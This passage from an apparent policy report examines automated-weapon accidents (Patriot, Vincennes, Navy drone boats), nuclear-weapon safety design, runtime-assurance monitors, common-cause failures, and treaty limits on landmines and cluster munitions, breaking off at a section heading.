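The Army had started with something like that restriction. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting missiles in a nuclear war, and the Army at first told units not to use the mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles and thought it had succeeded. According to Hawley, the Army then came to rely on automatic mode and reduced its crews' training and experience. Because of apparent success against one type of target, the Army had widened the conditions in which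 it used the mode without showing that the system could cope with skies full of friendly aircraft, which was a distribution shift even though Patriot had no learning component.

According to the Defense Science Board, by 2003 there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy ballistic missile. At that ratio, software that misclassified one flight in 4,000 as a missile would produce as many false missiles as real ones. Crews had little practice in spotting the false ones. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had withered.

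### How quickly the rules changed

| Response | When it came |
|---|---|
| Commanders put launchers on standby | within days of the Tornado's loss |
| The Air Force stopped Patriot units firing without its permission, even in self-defence | after the loss of the F/A-18, during the same campaign |
| The British published recommendations, including an IFF check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every IFF failure | 14 months after the Tornado's loss |
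| The Defense Science Board publicly recommended more control by operators | about 22 months after |
| The Army tested revised software and a larger command team | more than three years after |

The two quick responses show that an army can change what a weapon is permitted to do within days, but also that improvising such changes is dangerous. The standby rule added a step that one officer misunderstood, and a pilot died. Taking the batteries out of automatic mode would have made that mistake less likely, but Hawley thinks operators need more automation than semi-automatic mode provides to engage a ballistic missile.

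The Air Force's rule was clearer and stopped the shootdowns, but it left Patriot largely unable to defend against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can get permission to fire. Luckily, no more missiles came. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

The slower responses addressed the causes more directly, with mixed results. Hawley wrote that during the 2006 test of the revised software, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of its operators than the existing training standard provided. Yet the request for conditional release of the software mostly left out these problems and reported that all was well. By 2017 the Army had taught crews to question the system's classifications but had not lengthened their training much,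 and similar incidents still occurred when tests departed from the script.

An Army board also recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, saying he could have aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley objected that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and Central Command announced no disciplinary action. Punishing the officer would not have changed the automatic mode, which would have responded to the next officer's order in the same way.

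### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and weapons, had accurately tracked the airliner as it climbed, but the crew told their captain that it was descending towards them.

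The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how the ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14. An operator in the command room detected an IFF code associated with Iranian F-14s and announced that the contact was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had pointed his IFF equipment at the airfield the airliner had left, which military aircraft also used, and he needed to move the setting by hand to follow the airliner. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

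Another operator then reported that the contact was descending, although his screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced of a threat misperceives evidence that does not fit. The officer who passed the report to the captain did not check his own screen, and the captain's large displays could not show altitude in real time.

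The captain was also fighting Iranian gunboats, with one of his guns jammed. The airliner had left 27 minutes late and did not answer his warnings. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that the captain had less than a minute to decide.

Senior officers disagreed about whether the misreading caused the attack. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because a possibly hostile aircraft was still approaching. Both men belonged to the chain of command that had sent the ship there, and Crowe put the main blame on Iran, so their judgements about responsibility deserve some caution. The finding that Aegis had measured the altitude correctly is based on the ship's data tapes.

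The United States knew of the general hazard and had warned airlines in September 1987 that aircraft that failed to identify themselves near its ships could be at risk. That warning could not prevent a ship's crew from misreading their screens.

The Patriot crews had trusted a wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew misread correct data. An order to trust the computer more might have helped on the ship but would have made things worse in Iraq. In both cases the operators needed to see a simple measurement before firing. The Vincennes displayed altitude on a smaller screen, and Riggs reported that a Patriot operator could press a tab to see whether a target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. In White's case the interceptors launched before anyone checked. Checking the speed might not have saved him anyway if interference had produced the track.

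The inquiry was much faster than those into Patriot. The investigating admiral reported on 28 July, and the secretary of defense approved the findings on 19 August, less than seven weeks after the shootdown. His team used the data tapes to reconstruct the crucial minutes second by second and find where the crew's memories were wrong. A rule could make a working recorder a condition of using an automated weapon, which would be easier than arguing for years about what happened.

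Crowe recommended work on the Aegis displays, including a way to show the captain whether a contact was climbing or descending, but his endorsement set no deadline. The lesson also did not reach the Army. When Hawley reviewed two decades of human-factors documents on Patriot, he found no mention of the Vincennes, although specialists had discussed the case widely and the two systems had much in common.

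### A gun and some boats

In October 2007 an automated anti-aircraft gun fired uncontrollably during a South African army exercise and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports suggested a possible computer fault, while a later military inquiry reportedly blamed a mechanical failure. Because the cause is disputed, the accident is weak evidence about software, though people often cite it as an example of a robot weapon going out of control. It still shows that a weapon can do great harm on a training range, where its owners control the conditions and no enemy is trying to deceive it.

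US Navy trials of autonomous boats off California in 2025 produced a different type of failure. Reuters reported that one boat stalled and another ran into it. In a separate test, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the towing vessel, throwing its captain into the water. The Wall Street Journal described an exercise in which more than a dozen boats rejected their commands and automatically idled as a precaution, which left them drifting where other vessels could hit them.

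These trials show that stopping is not always safe. A boat alone on open water can usually cut its engine without endangering anyone, but one that stops in a moving formation becomes an obstacle. Testers who tried the automatic stop on one boat at a time could easily miss this. The trials reveal little about target recognition, since none of the boats chose a wrong target.

### Claims about Libya and Ukraine

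Accounts of autonomous weapons in battle rarely contain enough detail to answer the four questions. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described how the Libyan government used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. Just Security explains that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, which led some analysts to conclude that they were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. Whether the software selected any of the targets remains unconfirmed.

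The evidence about Russia's V2U drone has a similar gap. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition that Russia had deployed by February 2025. It can reportedly find, choose and attack a target by itself, even when jamming cuts off radio control. These claims about its capabilities come from one side in the war, and they do not establish how Russian soldiers have used the drone or how often it has hit the wrong target.

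The July 2026 deaths in Zaporizhzhia are better documented because investigators recovered the drone's computer and code. But an investigator would also need a record of the drone's orders and decisions to tell whether the software chose something its users did not want.

### The accidents and near misses nobody counted

Few cases are well documented, and those that are became so partly because the victims were allied airmen or airline passengers. Governments also withhold much of the evidence. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and its public summary has only a few pages of findings. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary on White's death.

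Neither Patriot in 2003 nor Aegis in 1988 had a learning component. Once the British board knew that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, it could recommend narrower ones. A learned target recogniser has no such written criteria for an investigator to find and correct. It may still make fewer errors than the older software, but these accidents cannot show whether it does. They are more useful as evidence about the people who work with these weapons, who would have much the same problems with time, training and trust if the software were learned.

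The accidents also can't provide a dependable failure rate. American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign and two of them hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 percent. That figure is the more useful one for an officer looking at a missile icon. A pilot planning a flight has more use for the rate per sortie, which was roughly one in 20,000, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Both rates are very uncertain. Even if the engagements were independent, two errors in 11 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 47 percent at 95 percent confidence.

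A count of near misses would help, and a proposed US repository of incidents might supply one. After the 1991 war there were only anecdotes about Patriots almost firing on friendly aircraft, according to Hawley, and the Army concluded that the system had done well. Riggs reported that there were hundreds of false missile tracks in 2003 and that one officer in Kuwait told his superiors about them daily. The Army's published account of Patriot's performance in the 2003 war did not mention the false tracks.

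## Safeguards that do not depend on knowing the failure

If engineers cannot list a weapon's failures or measure how often they occur, they can still try to limit the harm from a failure, whatever its cause. The designers of American nuclear weapons took this idea furthest. They adopted it around 1970, after accidents and tests showed that they could not predict what a crash or a fire would do to a bomb.

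### The accident at Goldsboro

Crews originally kept a bomb's nuclear core separate until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s, manufacturers began sealing the core inside the weapon, which then relied on switches to keep electricity away from the parts that would detonate it.

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the overall safety of American nuclear weapons, describes the accident in the history *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. One bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of them. Only a low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives. On other occasions, bombers had flown with that type of switch enabled because of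 a short circuit or human error.

Designers had also fitted weapons with sensors that allowed arming only after detecting a certain acceleration or air pressure. But a bomb that falls out of a broken aircraft may go through much the same conditions as one that a crew drops on purpose, so the sensors could not distinguish an accident from an attack.

### The 1968 criteria

Officials tried to decide what chance of an accidental explosion the public would accept. An early Pentagon study proposed a maximum of 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, agencies were using figures that nobody could compare, because some assumed that an accident had already happened while others included the chance of one. It was also often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime.

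In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, settled the definitions. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, prints his letter. Before the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming, the chance of a nuclear detonation must not exceed:

- 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and handling;
- 1 in a million for each accident the weapon is in.

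The accident limit applies once an accident has happened, so nobody had to estimate how often bombers crash. Engineers still had to show that a weapon met the limit, and a new safety group at Sandia concluded that existing methods could not show this. The United States has recorded 32 nuclear weapon accidents, none with a nuclear detonation, but in several of them the core was not in the bomb. Even if all 32 had been independent trials of the same weapon, the upper confidence bound on the chance of a detonation would be about 9 percent per accident.

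### Why physics replaced lists of accidents

In December 1964 a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire. The weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, which Wolfgang says their designers had not anticipated. Engineers who listed the likely accidents and designed for each one could therefore have missed this one.

Even a complete list would not have been enough, because engineers did not know how the parts would behave. They assumed that soldered joints would separate in a fire and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, reports that these assumptions had no technical basis and that some short circuits led to more dangerous faults. In tests, circuit boards melted and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The safety group displayed the damaged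 parts in a "burned board room" to persuade managers and visiting officials.

Sandia then set itself the goal of "assured safety". In Donnell's definition, this means a design that is safe in any accident, "whether or not that scenario has been specifically accounted for". It relies on three principles:

- Isolation: barriers keep electricity, and any other energy that could set off the weapon, away from the parts needed for detonation.
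- Incompatibility: the signal that opens the barriers is one that an accident is very unlikely to produce.
- Inoperability: in a severe accident, a part needed for detonation stops working for good before the barriers fail.

A simplified account of a fuel fire shows how the principles work together:

1. A metal barrier surrounds the parts needed for detonation. Arming signals can get through only by way of strong links, which are switches built to stay in the safe position during a crash or fire.
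2. A strong link opens the path only for a complex pattern called the unique signal. The weapon does not store this pattern before the crew arms it, so damaged circuits cannot replay it. A wrong pattern locks the switch permanently.
3. Stray current from the burning aircraft reaches the strong links but does not match the pattern.
4. As the temperature rises, a weak link fails. This is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, made with a material that melts well below the temperature at which the strong links give way.
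5. The strong links may eventually fail and let current in, but by then the weapon cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

Wolfgang compares this to putting a steel padlock and an ice cream bar in a fire. An engineer who knows their melting points can predict that the ice cream will melt first without knowing what started the fire or how long it will burn. The argument assumes that the weak link gets hot too, so designers have to consider fires that heat only one side of the weapon.

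This method still uses probabilities. Testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure to show directly that one safety device fails no more than once in a million accidents. Wolfgang notes that this would take far more parts than the weapons need. Designers instead use two subsystems that each fail no more than once in 1,000 accidents and multiply the two probabilities, which is valid only if the subsystems fail independently.

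The accident record cannot show how much the new designs helped, since there had been no accidental nuclear detonation before them either. The day after a B-52 crashed in Greenland in January 1968, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. This reduced the number of crashes that could involve a nuclear weapon, and it did not require anyone to know how a bomb would fail. The new designs took much longer to introduce. By 1990 only half of the stockpile had them, partly because refitting old weapons was expensive.

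### What does not carry over

Because a person always decides to use a nuclear weapon, its designers can use a signal that accidents are very unlikely to reproduce. An autonomous weapon is meant to fire in response to what its sensors detect, so the final signal comes from the battlefield. If a caravan under a low sun looks enough like a propane tank, it supplies that signal by accident. A learning weapon therefore has the same weakness as the early bombs whose sensors could not distinguish a deliberate drop from a crash.

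Inoperability doesn't help with this error either. A weak link fails because heat or crushing destroys it, but a weapon that mistakes a caravan for a propane tank can be undamaged. *A thematic approach to system safety* describes how Sandia developed its nuclear methods into a general process for designing safer systems. An engineer who applied that process to a target recogniser would have no equivalent of a melting point to rely on.

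The principles are still useful before and after the weapon searches for targets. An army can require a coded signal before the warhead will arm, so a drone that falls off a truck cannot attack anyone. The warhead can also become inert when its battery runs down, as some landmines do. Donnell suggests that a conventional missile could destroy itself if it veers off course, and that a nuclear weapon could be designed not to detonate outside the correct location. These devices limit when and where a weapon can attack without having to determine whether the target is the right one.

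### The school bus

Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, illustrates how such limits work in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) with an imagined drone. It circles over an area until it detects an armoured vehicle, then dives into it and explodes. In his example, tests show that the drone recognises 99 percent of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one in ten school buses for armoured vehicles.

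The number of wrong attacks depends on how many buses the drones meet, as well as on the 99 percent figure. Suppose an army flies these drones over a 100-square-mile district for 24 hours, with enough of them that one is always free to attack. They detect armoured vehicles 60 times and school buses 240 times, 200 by day and 40 at night. If each detection of a bus carries a separate 10 percent chance of an attack, the army should expect 24 attacks on buses.

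Trumbull proposes flying at night, when children are unlikely to be on board, and keeping the drones at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are usually parked. The commander might also use the drones only in the quarter of the district with the most armoured vehicles. With invented numbers, the effect could look like this:

| Limits | Buses detected | Expected attacks on buses | Expected attacks on armoured vehicles |
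|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 24 | 59 |
| Night only | 40 | 4 | 30 |
| Night only, nothing near schools | 4 | 0.4 | 28 |
| Night only, nothing near schools, a quarter of the district | 1 | 0.1 | 20 |

The three limits together cut expected attacks on buses by a factor of 240 and on armoured vehicles by about two thirds. The table assumes that the drones never attack anything within the zone around a school. Trumbull's suggestion, to keep them from flying there, would be weaker because a camera can see a bus from much farther away than 500 feet.

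### Limits for a confusion nobody has found

The commander chose night flights and school zones because the testers had found the problem with buses. Suppose the recogniser also mistakes one bakery van in ten for an armoured vehicle, and no one knows. Without limits, the drones would detect the vans 120 times and attack 12 times. Flying only at night would prevent none of these attacks because the vans deliver before dawn, and the school zones would prevent few or none. Restricting the drones to a quarter of the district would cut the number of attacks to about three if the vans are spread evenly.

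Shorter flights also help against unknown confusions. If the drones flew for three hours instead of 24, and the commander chose the hours without knowing about the vans, the expected number of attacks on vans would fall on average from 12 to 1.5. But it could be higher if the three hours were just before dawn.

A limit on the number of drones gives a firmer guarantee because it caps what Scharre calls damage potential. Ten drones that each explode on their target can make at most ten wrong attacks, even if the recogniser misidentifies every target. A smaller warhead also reduces the harm from each attack, whatever the drone hits. Trumbull recommends smaller warheads for attacks in towns to protect people near a correctly identified vehicle, though a small warhead could still kill everyone inside a van.

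General limits also stop attacks on real targets, while a no-attack zone around a school stops very few. An army should therefore use specific limits for the confusions it has found and general limits for those it may have missed.

It can base the general limits on how much the weapon has been tested by applying the upper bound to each vehicle encountered instead of each mission. After 3,000 trials with representative civilian vehicles and no wrong attacks, the bound is 1 wrong attack per 1,000 vehicles, so a commander who accepts 0.1 expected wrong attacks can let the drones encounter 100 civilian vehicles. This would allow 12 minutes of flight over a road with 500 vehicles an hour, or 20 days over a desert with five vehicles a day. With only 300 such trials, the road allowance would fall to 72 seconds. The accuracy of these time limits depends on the accuracy of the traffic forecast.

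Limits on time and area also help when the recogniser identifies the target correctly. Trumbull points out that a weapon may find a tank in an open field or in a town, where attacking it could kill many more civilians. A commander who does not know where the attack will happen cannot easily estimate that harm.

An army can enforce some of these limits without relying on software. It can limit the number of attacks by loading fewer munitions and limit flight time by fitting a smaller battery. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* warns that a remote "kill switch" would stop a malfunctioning weapon only if the radio link still worked and the software still responded. A limit on area is harder to enforce because the weapon has to determine its position, and an enemy may jam or fake satellite navigation signals.

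### A monitor with a simple backup

Engineers can have a separate program enforce such limits on the learning component, an approach called runtime assurance. A monitor checks the commands of a complex controller and hands control to a simpler, verified backup if the next command would be unsafe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this arrangement as a complement to testing and verification beforehand.

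Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a case in which the complex controller was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled it level and pulled it up. The system needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying, and it would have responded the same way to a software error that produced the same dive.

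The monitor has to act while the backup can still keep the system within its limits. An object moving straight towards a boundary at speed *v*, with a maximum deceleration of *a*, needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. A drone flying at 40 metres a second that can slow by 4 metres a second every second needs 200 metres, so the backup must take over at least that far from the edge of the permitted area. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if wind or a faulty position reading makes this calculation wrong, so engineers have to add a margin.

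The monitor does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers do not have to verify the monitor again each time they update the controller. An army that retrains its recogniser every month can therefore still rely on its earlier evidence that the drone will stay within the permitted area.

However, a monitor can enforce only what it can check. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier work has mostly protected the vehicle itself, for example from collisions or leaving the drivable area. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a monitor that uses laser measurements to detect obstacles a self-driving car's learned software has missed. The monitor is guaranteed to detect obstacles that are tall enough for their distance, but not to identify what they are.

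A weapon has to identify objects, and engineers would have much less need for a learned recogniser if they could write a simple, verified program that recognised tanks. A monitor could still reject objects that fail a basic measurement. Many school buses are longer than a typical armoured vehicle, so a length check using a separate sensor could prevent some attacks on buses. It would also prevent attacks on other long objects that nobody had thought of, but not on a van of the permitted length.

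Bansal and colleagues also try to reduce unnecessary stops. When the main software proposes an unsafe action, their monitor reports which limit the action would break, and the software proposes another. The monitor takes over only if the new proposal is also unsafe. This is safe as long as the monitor never approves an unsafe action. An army could reasonably use the method to choose a flight path, where the monitor can check the limits exactly. Using it to choose targets would be dangerous, because each new proposal would give a faulty recogniser another chance to get a wrong target past an imperfect check.

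### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a weapon has three safeguards against a wrong attack, such as an area limit, a monitor and an operator, and each fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, all three will fail together 1 time in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that one tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. This common-cause failure happens 1 time in 1,000. Adding the chance that the remaining failures coincide hardly changes the total:

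0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

The weapon is then about 1,000 times less safe than first calculated. Adding a fourth safeguard that can fail from the same cause would barely help. For the common cause to add no more than 1 in a million to the chance of failure, it would have to account for no more than 1 in 10,000 of each safeguard's failures. Testers could hardly ever show this, because they would need to observe an enormous number of failures.

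At Goldsboro, a single event, the breakup of an aircraft, defeated three of four safety mechanisms. Weaver warns that safety subsystems become harder to keep independent as a design grows more complex. According to work cited in *GURU*, the main common-cause concern in the digital controls of nuclear plants is a software fault that every identical copy shares. The established defence is to use different designs, but Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that this helps less than one might hope.

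Making safeguards depend on different physical things is more promising. For example, an enemy who jams a drone's radio may also cut its satellite signal, disabling both the operator's control and the area limit, but a mechanical timer would keep running. Strong links and weak links go further because the fire that threatens the strong link also destroys the weak link, so the common cause itself helps to make the weapon safe. A drone could work in a similar way if its warhead needed a continuous signal to stay armed, because jamming would then disarm it. But an enemy could then protect its tanks by jamming the signal, and armies buy autonomous weapons partly because they keep working despite jamming.

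Officials who review a safety case should ask for a list of what each safeguard needs to work, such as power, position data, a camera or a radio link. If two safeguards need the same thing, officials should not multiply their failure rates. The list will not reveal every shared cause of failure, so officials should be suspicious of any very small figure that comes from multiplying larger ones.

### When stopping can kill

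A backup is useful only if the system has a safe state to reach, one in which it does no harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a car stopping, a fixed-wing aircraft flying in circles, and a spacecraft entering a safe orbit. Preventing a nuclear explosion does not prevent all harm from a nuclear weapon. In 1966, a collision dropped four bombs near Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered radioactive material, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation.

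A drone carrying explosives can circle until its fuel or battery runs out, but then it has to come down. It could fly home, dive into empty ground chosen beforehand, or disarm its warhead and fall. The first two options require an accurate position fix, and a disarmed drone can still kill someone it lands on. If the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia had aborted its attack over the same street, it might still have fallen on the people below. For other systems, stopping can be dangerous when something is moving nearby, as with the Navy's idling boats.

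For a defensive weapon, holding fire may be the deadlier error. Suppose that the interceptor always works, that a missile would kill 20 people if it got through, and that a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft would kill two. If *q* is the chance that the object is a missile, the expected number of deaths is 20*q* from holding fire and 2(1 − *q*) from firing. Firing therefore leads to fewer expected deaths when *q* is above 2/22, or about 9 percent. When a monitor reports that an object is unlike any it has encountered before, nobody has a good estimate of *q*, so it is not clear whether firing or holding fire is safer.

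When a weapon that hunts tanks holds fire, the only consequence is usually a missed tank, although that tank may go on to kill soldiers or civilians. A rule can therefore require such a weapon to hold fire when there is doubt. A missile defence system needs a different default, which its commanders should choose before the attack rather than leave to a monitor.

A rule could require the developer to specify what a weapon will do when it stops, for each place where an army wants to use it, and to demonstrate this with as many weapons as will operate together. Letting a drone fall may be acceptable over open sea. If no fallback is safe over a city, the army can stop the drone without endangering people below only before launch.

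## How fixed limits and adaptive oversight have worked for other hazards

A landmine explodes when someone steps on it, without an operator, and can stay armed for years after a war ends. In the 1990s, diplomats agreed that some mines must become safe automatically, and they limited how often mines could fail to do so. Those limits and later ones on cluster munitions show what happens to fixed rules for weapons. Adaptive oversight has a fuller record in civil aviation and medicine.

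### Numbers for mines

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II, limits how often mines may fail to disable themselves. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states are now discussing autonomous weapons. The limits, set out in an annex, cover antipersonnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter and those that soldiers lay by hand outside marked areas. At most 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that permanently disables it, for example when its battery runs out. With both mechanisms, at most 1 mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

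If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may remain intact after 30 days, but no more than ten may still function after 120. If one mine in ten fails to destroy itself, and the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup must fail no more than 1 time in 100 to meet that limit. The backup is the cleverer part of the rule because a mine that needs battery power to explode becomes harmless when the battery dies, whatever stopped it from destroying itself.

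Soldiers may lay mines without these features by hand, but only inside a fenced and marked area that they guard, and they must clear the mines before they leave. This nearly passes the second test, because a less trustworthy mine gets a smaller operating envelope. But the envelope depends on which features a mine has, not on how much evidence there is that they work, so the protocol treats a self-destructing mine tested 20 times the same as one tested 20,000 times.

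The protocol fails the other two tests. It requires makers to design and build mines that meet the numerical limits, but it doesn't require a set number of trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 in 1,000 mines still works after 120 days, testers would have to leave about 3,000 in the ground for that long and find none working. The protocol has no inspectors, so governments send one another annual reports and consult if a problem arises. A state that could not comply at once was allowed to wait up to nine years before applying the limits to its older mines. The protocol also does not automatically tighten the rules for using mines if they perform worse in the field than on the test range.

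The numerical limits also do not cover antivehicle mines. If aircraft or artillery scatter these mines, the protocol requires an effective way to destroy or neutralise them only "to the extent feasible". Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes a finding by campaigners that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines from the air in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026.

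### The American 1 percent rule

A cluster munition opens in the air and releases dozens or hundreds of small bombs called bomblets. Bomblets that fail to explode can kill people decades later. In June 2008 the US Department of Defense decided that any cluster munition its forces used after 2018 must leave less than 1 percent of its bomblets unexploded. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) calls this requirement "unwaiverable". Until the deadline, forces could use less reliable types with the approval of a combatant commander, one of the department's most senior officers.

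The limit never took effect. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan delayed it indefinitely in a memorandum signed on 30 November 2017, 13 months before it was due to start, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017). Combatant commanders kept the power to approve the old weapons, and the department no longer had a deadline for replacing them. The department may buy only weapons that meet the 1 percent standard or have other safety features. A system that disarms or destroys the bomblets within 15 minutes is enough to qualify, according to The War Zone's *Here’s What You Need to Know About the US Military’s New Cluster*.

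The two main reasons in Shanahan's memorandum were that potential enemies had developed ways to limit American power and that the department had underfunded replacements for several years. He and the admiral in charge of American forces in the Pacific also cited a possible war with North Korea. None of this was evidence about how often bomblets fail. The department had given itself ten years to replace the weapon, had not done so, and still wanted to be able to use it.

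The rule was therefore fixed for commanders but not for their superiors, who could replace it with a memorandum. It also does poorly on the third test, because permission changed in response to military need rather than anything officials had learned about the hazard.

### What the M85 did in Lebanon

Even if the department had kept its limit, somebody would have had to measure the failure rate. The M85, an Israeli bomblet, shows how much a measured rate can differ from the rate in war. An artillery shell carries 49 of them, and each has a backup mechanism meant to detonate it if the impact fuze fails. According to Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines and opposes cluster munitions, producers' tests showed failure rates as low as 1 percent, which convinced many countries to buy the M85.

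King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, set such claims against what people found on the ground:

| Source of the figure | Share of bomblets that failed |
|---|---|
| British commanders' assumption in Iraq, 2003 | 0.74 percent |
| British trial in Norway, 2005 | 2.3 percent |
| Recollections of a clearance expert in southern Iraq, 2003 | about 4 to 8 percent |
| Three strike sites in Lebanon, 2006 | at least 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 percent |

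British forces fired 102,802 of these bomblets in Iraq. The bomblets would have left about 760 duds at the failure rate the commanders assumed, but between 4,000 and 8,000 at the rates the clearance expert remembered.

The evidence from Lebanon is firmer, because teams studied six sites in detail and fully cleared four of them, above and below ground. They left out shells that had hit the ground without opening properly; counting them would have raised the rates. The teams got usable figures for three sites and could say only that the rate at the other three was considerably above 1 percent.

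There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Every site was on the list because somebody had found unexploded bomblets there, so a strike that left no duds would not have been counted. Israel did not release its firing data. At another site, a different organisation estimated a dud rate of only 1.5 to 3 percent, though it thought a proper search would find more. Norway, which led the talks on a ban, paid for the study. King and colleagues do not claim that 10 percent was the average for the whole war.

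Still, the choice of sites can hardly explain a gap this large. A failure rate of 10 percent means about five duds per shell. If bomblets failed independently 1 percent of the time, a shell would leave five or more duds only about once in 7,500 firings. Bomblets in the same shell share its spin, and too much spin damages them, so some shells will be much worse than others, which is another reason not to rely on an average. Conditions in Lebanon also favoured the M85, because the ground was mostly hard, the bomblets were fairly new, and the gun crews were under little stress. The makers had also tested the bomblets on hard ground, where the impact fuze usually works, so their tests rarely exercised the self-destruct mechanism.

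A numerical limit also leaves room to argue about what to count. Some manufacturers and governments counted only armed duds, which they called hazardous. Suppose 5,000 bomblets leave 350 duds, of which 35 are armed. The failure rate is 7 percent, but the "hazardous dud rate" is 0.7 percent, which would pass a 1 percent limit. Norwegian researchers tested whether unarmed duds were harmless by putting 133 of them in cement mixers to imitate rough handling. They expected none to explode, but 32 did.

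Finally, a limit on the dud rate does not limit the number of duds. By one estimate, Israel fired about four million bomblets into southern Lebanon in 2006. Even if every type had met the 1 percent standard, about 40,000 duds would still have remained on the ground.

### Why the 2008 convention has no failure rate

During negotiations for a cluster munitions treaty in 2007 and 2008, some governments wanted to exempt any bomblet that had a self-destruct mechanism or failed less than 1 percent of the time. King and colleagues argued that nobody would be able to check compliance, because each state would choose its own test conditions and most would keep the results secret. A state could also average a bad result with a good one, as Britain's defence ministry had already done when it combined a 2.3 percent failure rate from its trial in Norway with 0.74 percent from factory acceptance tests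 and reported 1.9 percent overall.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which negotiators adopted in May 2008, instead exempts weapons by their design. A munition that scatters explosive submunitions escapes the ban only if it meets all of these criteria:

- it contains fewer than ten submunitions;
- each one weighs more than four kilograms;
- each one is designed to detect and engage a single target;
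- each one has an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic way of deactivating itself.

An inspector can count and weigh submunitions without firing any. The M85 weighs 292 grams and is packed 49 to a shell, so it does not meet the first two criteria, whatever its failure rate. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) says the M85 study informed the negotiations, but this does not establish how much it influenced them.

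The limit of fewer than ten submunitions works even if every test result is wrong. One exempt munition can leave at most nine duds, while a shell full of M85s can leave 49. Like Scharre's concept of damage potential, this limit does not depend on how likely a failure is.

The third criterion treats automatic target detection as a safeguard, which is awkward for regulating autonomous weapons. A submunition that finds a tank by itself is less likely to spread explosions over a whole field. But the convention sets no limit on how often the sensor may pick the wrong object. A submunition that mistook one school bus in ten for a tank could meet all the criteria.

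The convention fails all three tests. Officials do not have to establish what is unknown about an exempt weapon, gaps in knowledge do not restrict its permitted uses, and new evidence does not change the rules unless the parties amend the text. The convention has nevertheless kept its members from using cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any state party since 2008. Some of that success comes from which states joined. The United States, Russia, China and Israel did not, and from mid-2025 to mid-2026 cluster munitions were used by Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of which were parties.

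### The states that left

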